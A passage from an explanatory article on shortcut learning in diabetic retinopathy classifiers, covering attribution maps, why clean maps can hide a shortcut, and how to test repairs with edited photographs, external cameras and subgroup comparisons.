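Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added three points overall and 12 points for mild disease, but neither difference was statistically significant. The time saving was significant, and it is plausible because a doctor can check a few boxes faster than a whole retina. On photographs that the network had misclassified, the researchers found no significant harm to the doctors' accuracy, but each task had only 15 such photographs, so they could have missed a moderate harm.

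The study did not test whether doctors would notice a shortcut, and the design does not prevent one. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels can easily contain a speck of dust or a notch, and the penalty treats a given amount of positive evidence the same whether it comes from a haemorrhage or from dust. A colour cast is visible in every patch and could add a little evidence to each. Another DR network, whose evidence map exactly accounts for its score, learned a planted marker inside the retina.

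The sparse BagNet offers a better way to measure such a shortcut. A developer can add up the evidence from patches along the border in thousands of photographs and see exactly how much of each logit came from there. As with Grad-CAM, if a dust spot and a microaneurysm fall in the same patch, the developer must still edit the photograph to separate their effects.

### Checking the repair

After a repair, developers often check whether the shortcut has disappeared from a new attribution map. Its disappearance is weak evidence that the repair worked, especially if the network was trained to produce a clean map. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that attribution methods are too unreliable to be a good training signal. Their method also trains the network to give stable explanations, and they report 20% fewer errors in testing than the best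 earlier methods.

The two-feature model shows how a clean map can mislead. Add a colour cast C, which is also +1 for every diseased training eye and −1 for every healthy one. Here are four models that perform identically on the training photographs, with the logits they give a diseased eye (L = 1) when the cues change:

| Model | Gradient for the notch | Notch and cast both +1 | Notch changed to −1 | Both changed to −1 |
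|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 3L + 4N | 4 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Real repair: 7L | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hidden notch: 3L + 4 × sign(N) | 0 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Moved to the cast: 3L + 4C | 0 | 7 | 7 | −1 |

In the third model, sign(N) jumps from −1 to +1 at N = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient is zero at every training photograph even though the notch matters as much as before. In the fourth, the repair removed the network's reliance on the notch, but the network now uses the cast, which no penalty covered. The maps of the notch are equally clean for all three altered models. Only testing with edited photographs can distinguish the models, and editing the notch alone would not reveal the fourth model's reliance on the cast.

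The most important test set therefore varies the cue and the disease separately. It should include diseased and healthy eyes, each with and without the notch, and developers should report results for each of the four groups, because an average can hide a failure in the smallest one. If real photographs of some combinations are rare, realistic edits can supply them. Other cues from the same camera should be tested the same way.

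Extra training alone can change the results, so for a fair comparison the original network should get the same further training without the repair. Pahde and colleagues did this with their unrepaired network. Training also varies from run to run, so it is best to train both versions several times.

The next step is an external test. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) describes a suitable design for retinal cameras, using a dataset with the same number of patients as BRSET. The researchers train a classifier and choose all its settings using only one camera's training and validation photographs, then test it on both cameras without further changes. The result on the first camera shows how well the classifier works in general, and the difference between the two results shows how much performance it loses when the camera changes.

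To judge a repair, developers can run this test on both the original and repaired networks. Suppose the original network's AUC falls from 0.95 on the first camera to 0.80 on the second, while the repaired network's falls from 0.93 to 0.90. The repair has lowered AUC by 0.02 on the first camera and raised it by 0.10 on the second. A small loss on the first camera is expected if the shortcut helped there, so it isn't a reason to reject the repair. If the developers use the second camera's results to choose the strength of the repair, the test is no longer external. Images from another clinic can also contain the same shortcut, so developers still need the test on edited photographs even when the external result is good.

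The developers should compare sensitivity and specificity by age, sex, camera and clinic before and after the repair, using thresholds they fixed beforehand. The results on mBRSET show that a repair aimed at one attribute can coincide with a wider gap in another, and that small groups make such gaps hard to interpret. If a group has 20 diseased eyes and the network finds 16 of them, the network's true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

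It is hard to find a published DR study that discovers a natural shortcut in a classifier, repairs it and retests the classifier in all these ways. Fernandes and colleagues come closest with natural attributes. They measured what the networks could predict, tried to remove it and compared subgroups, but they did not first show that any network used the attribute, and all their test photographs came from mBRSET. The planted-marker experiment separated the cue from the disease and used outside datasets. Its standard retinal mask also fixed the corner-marker shortcut, but the researchers had added that marker themselves.
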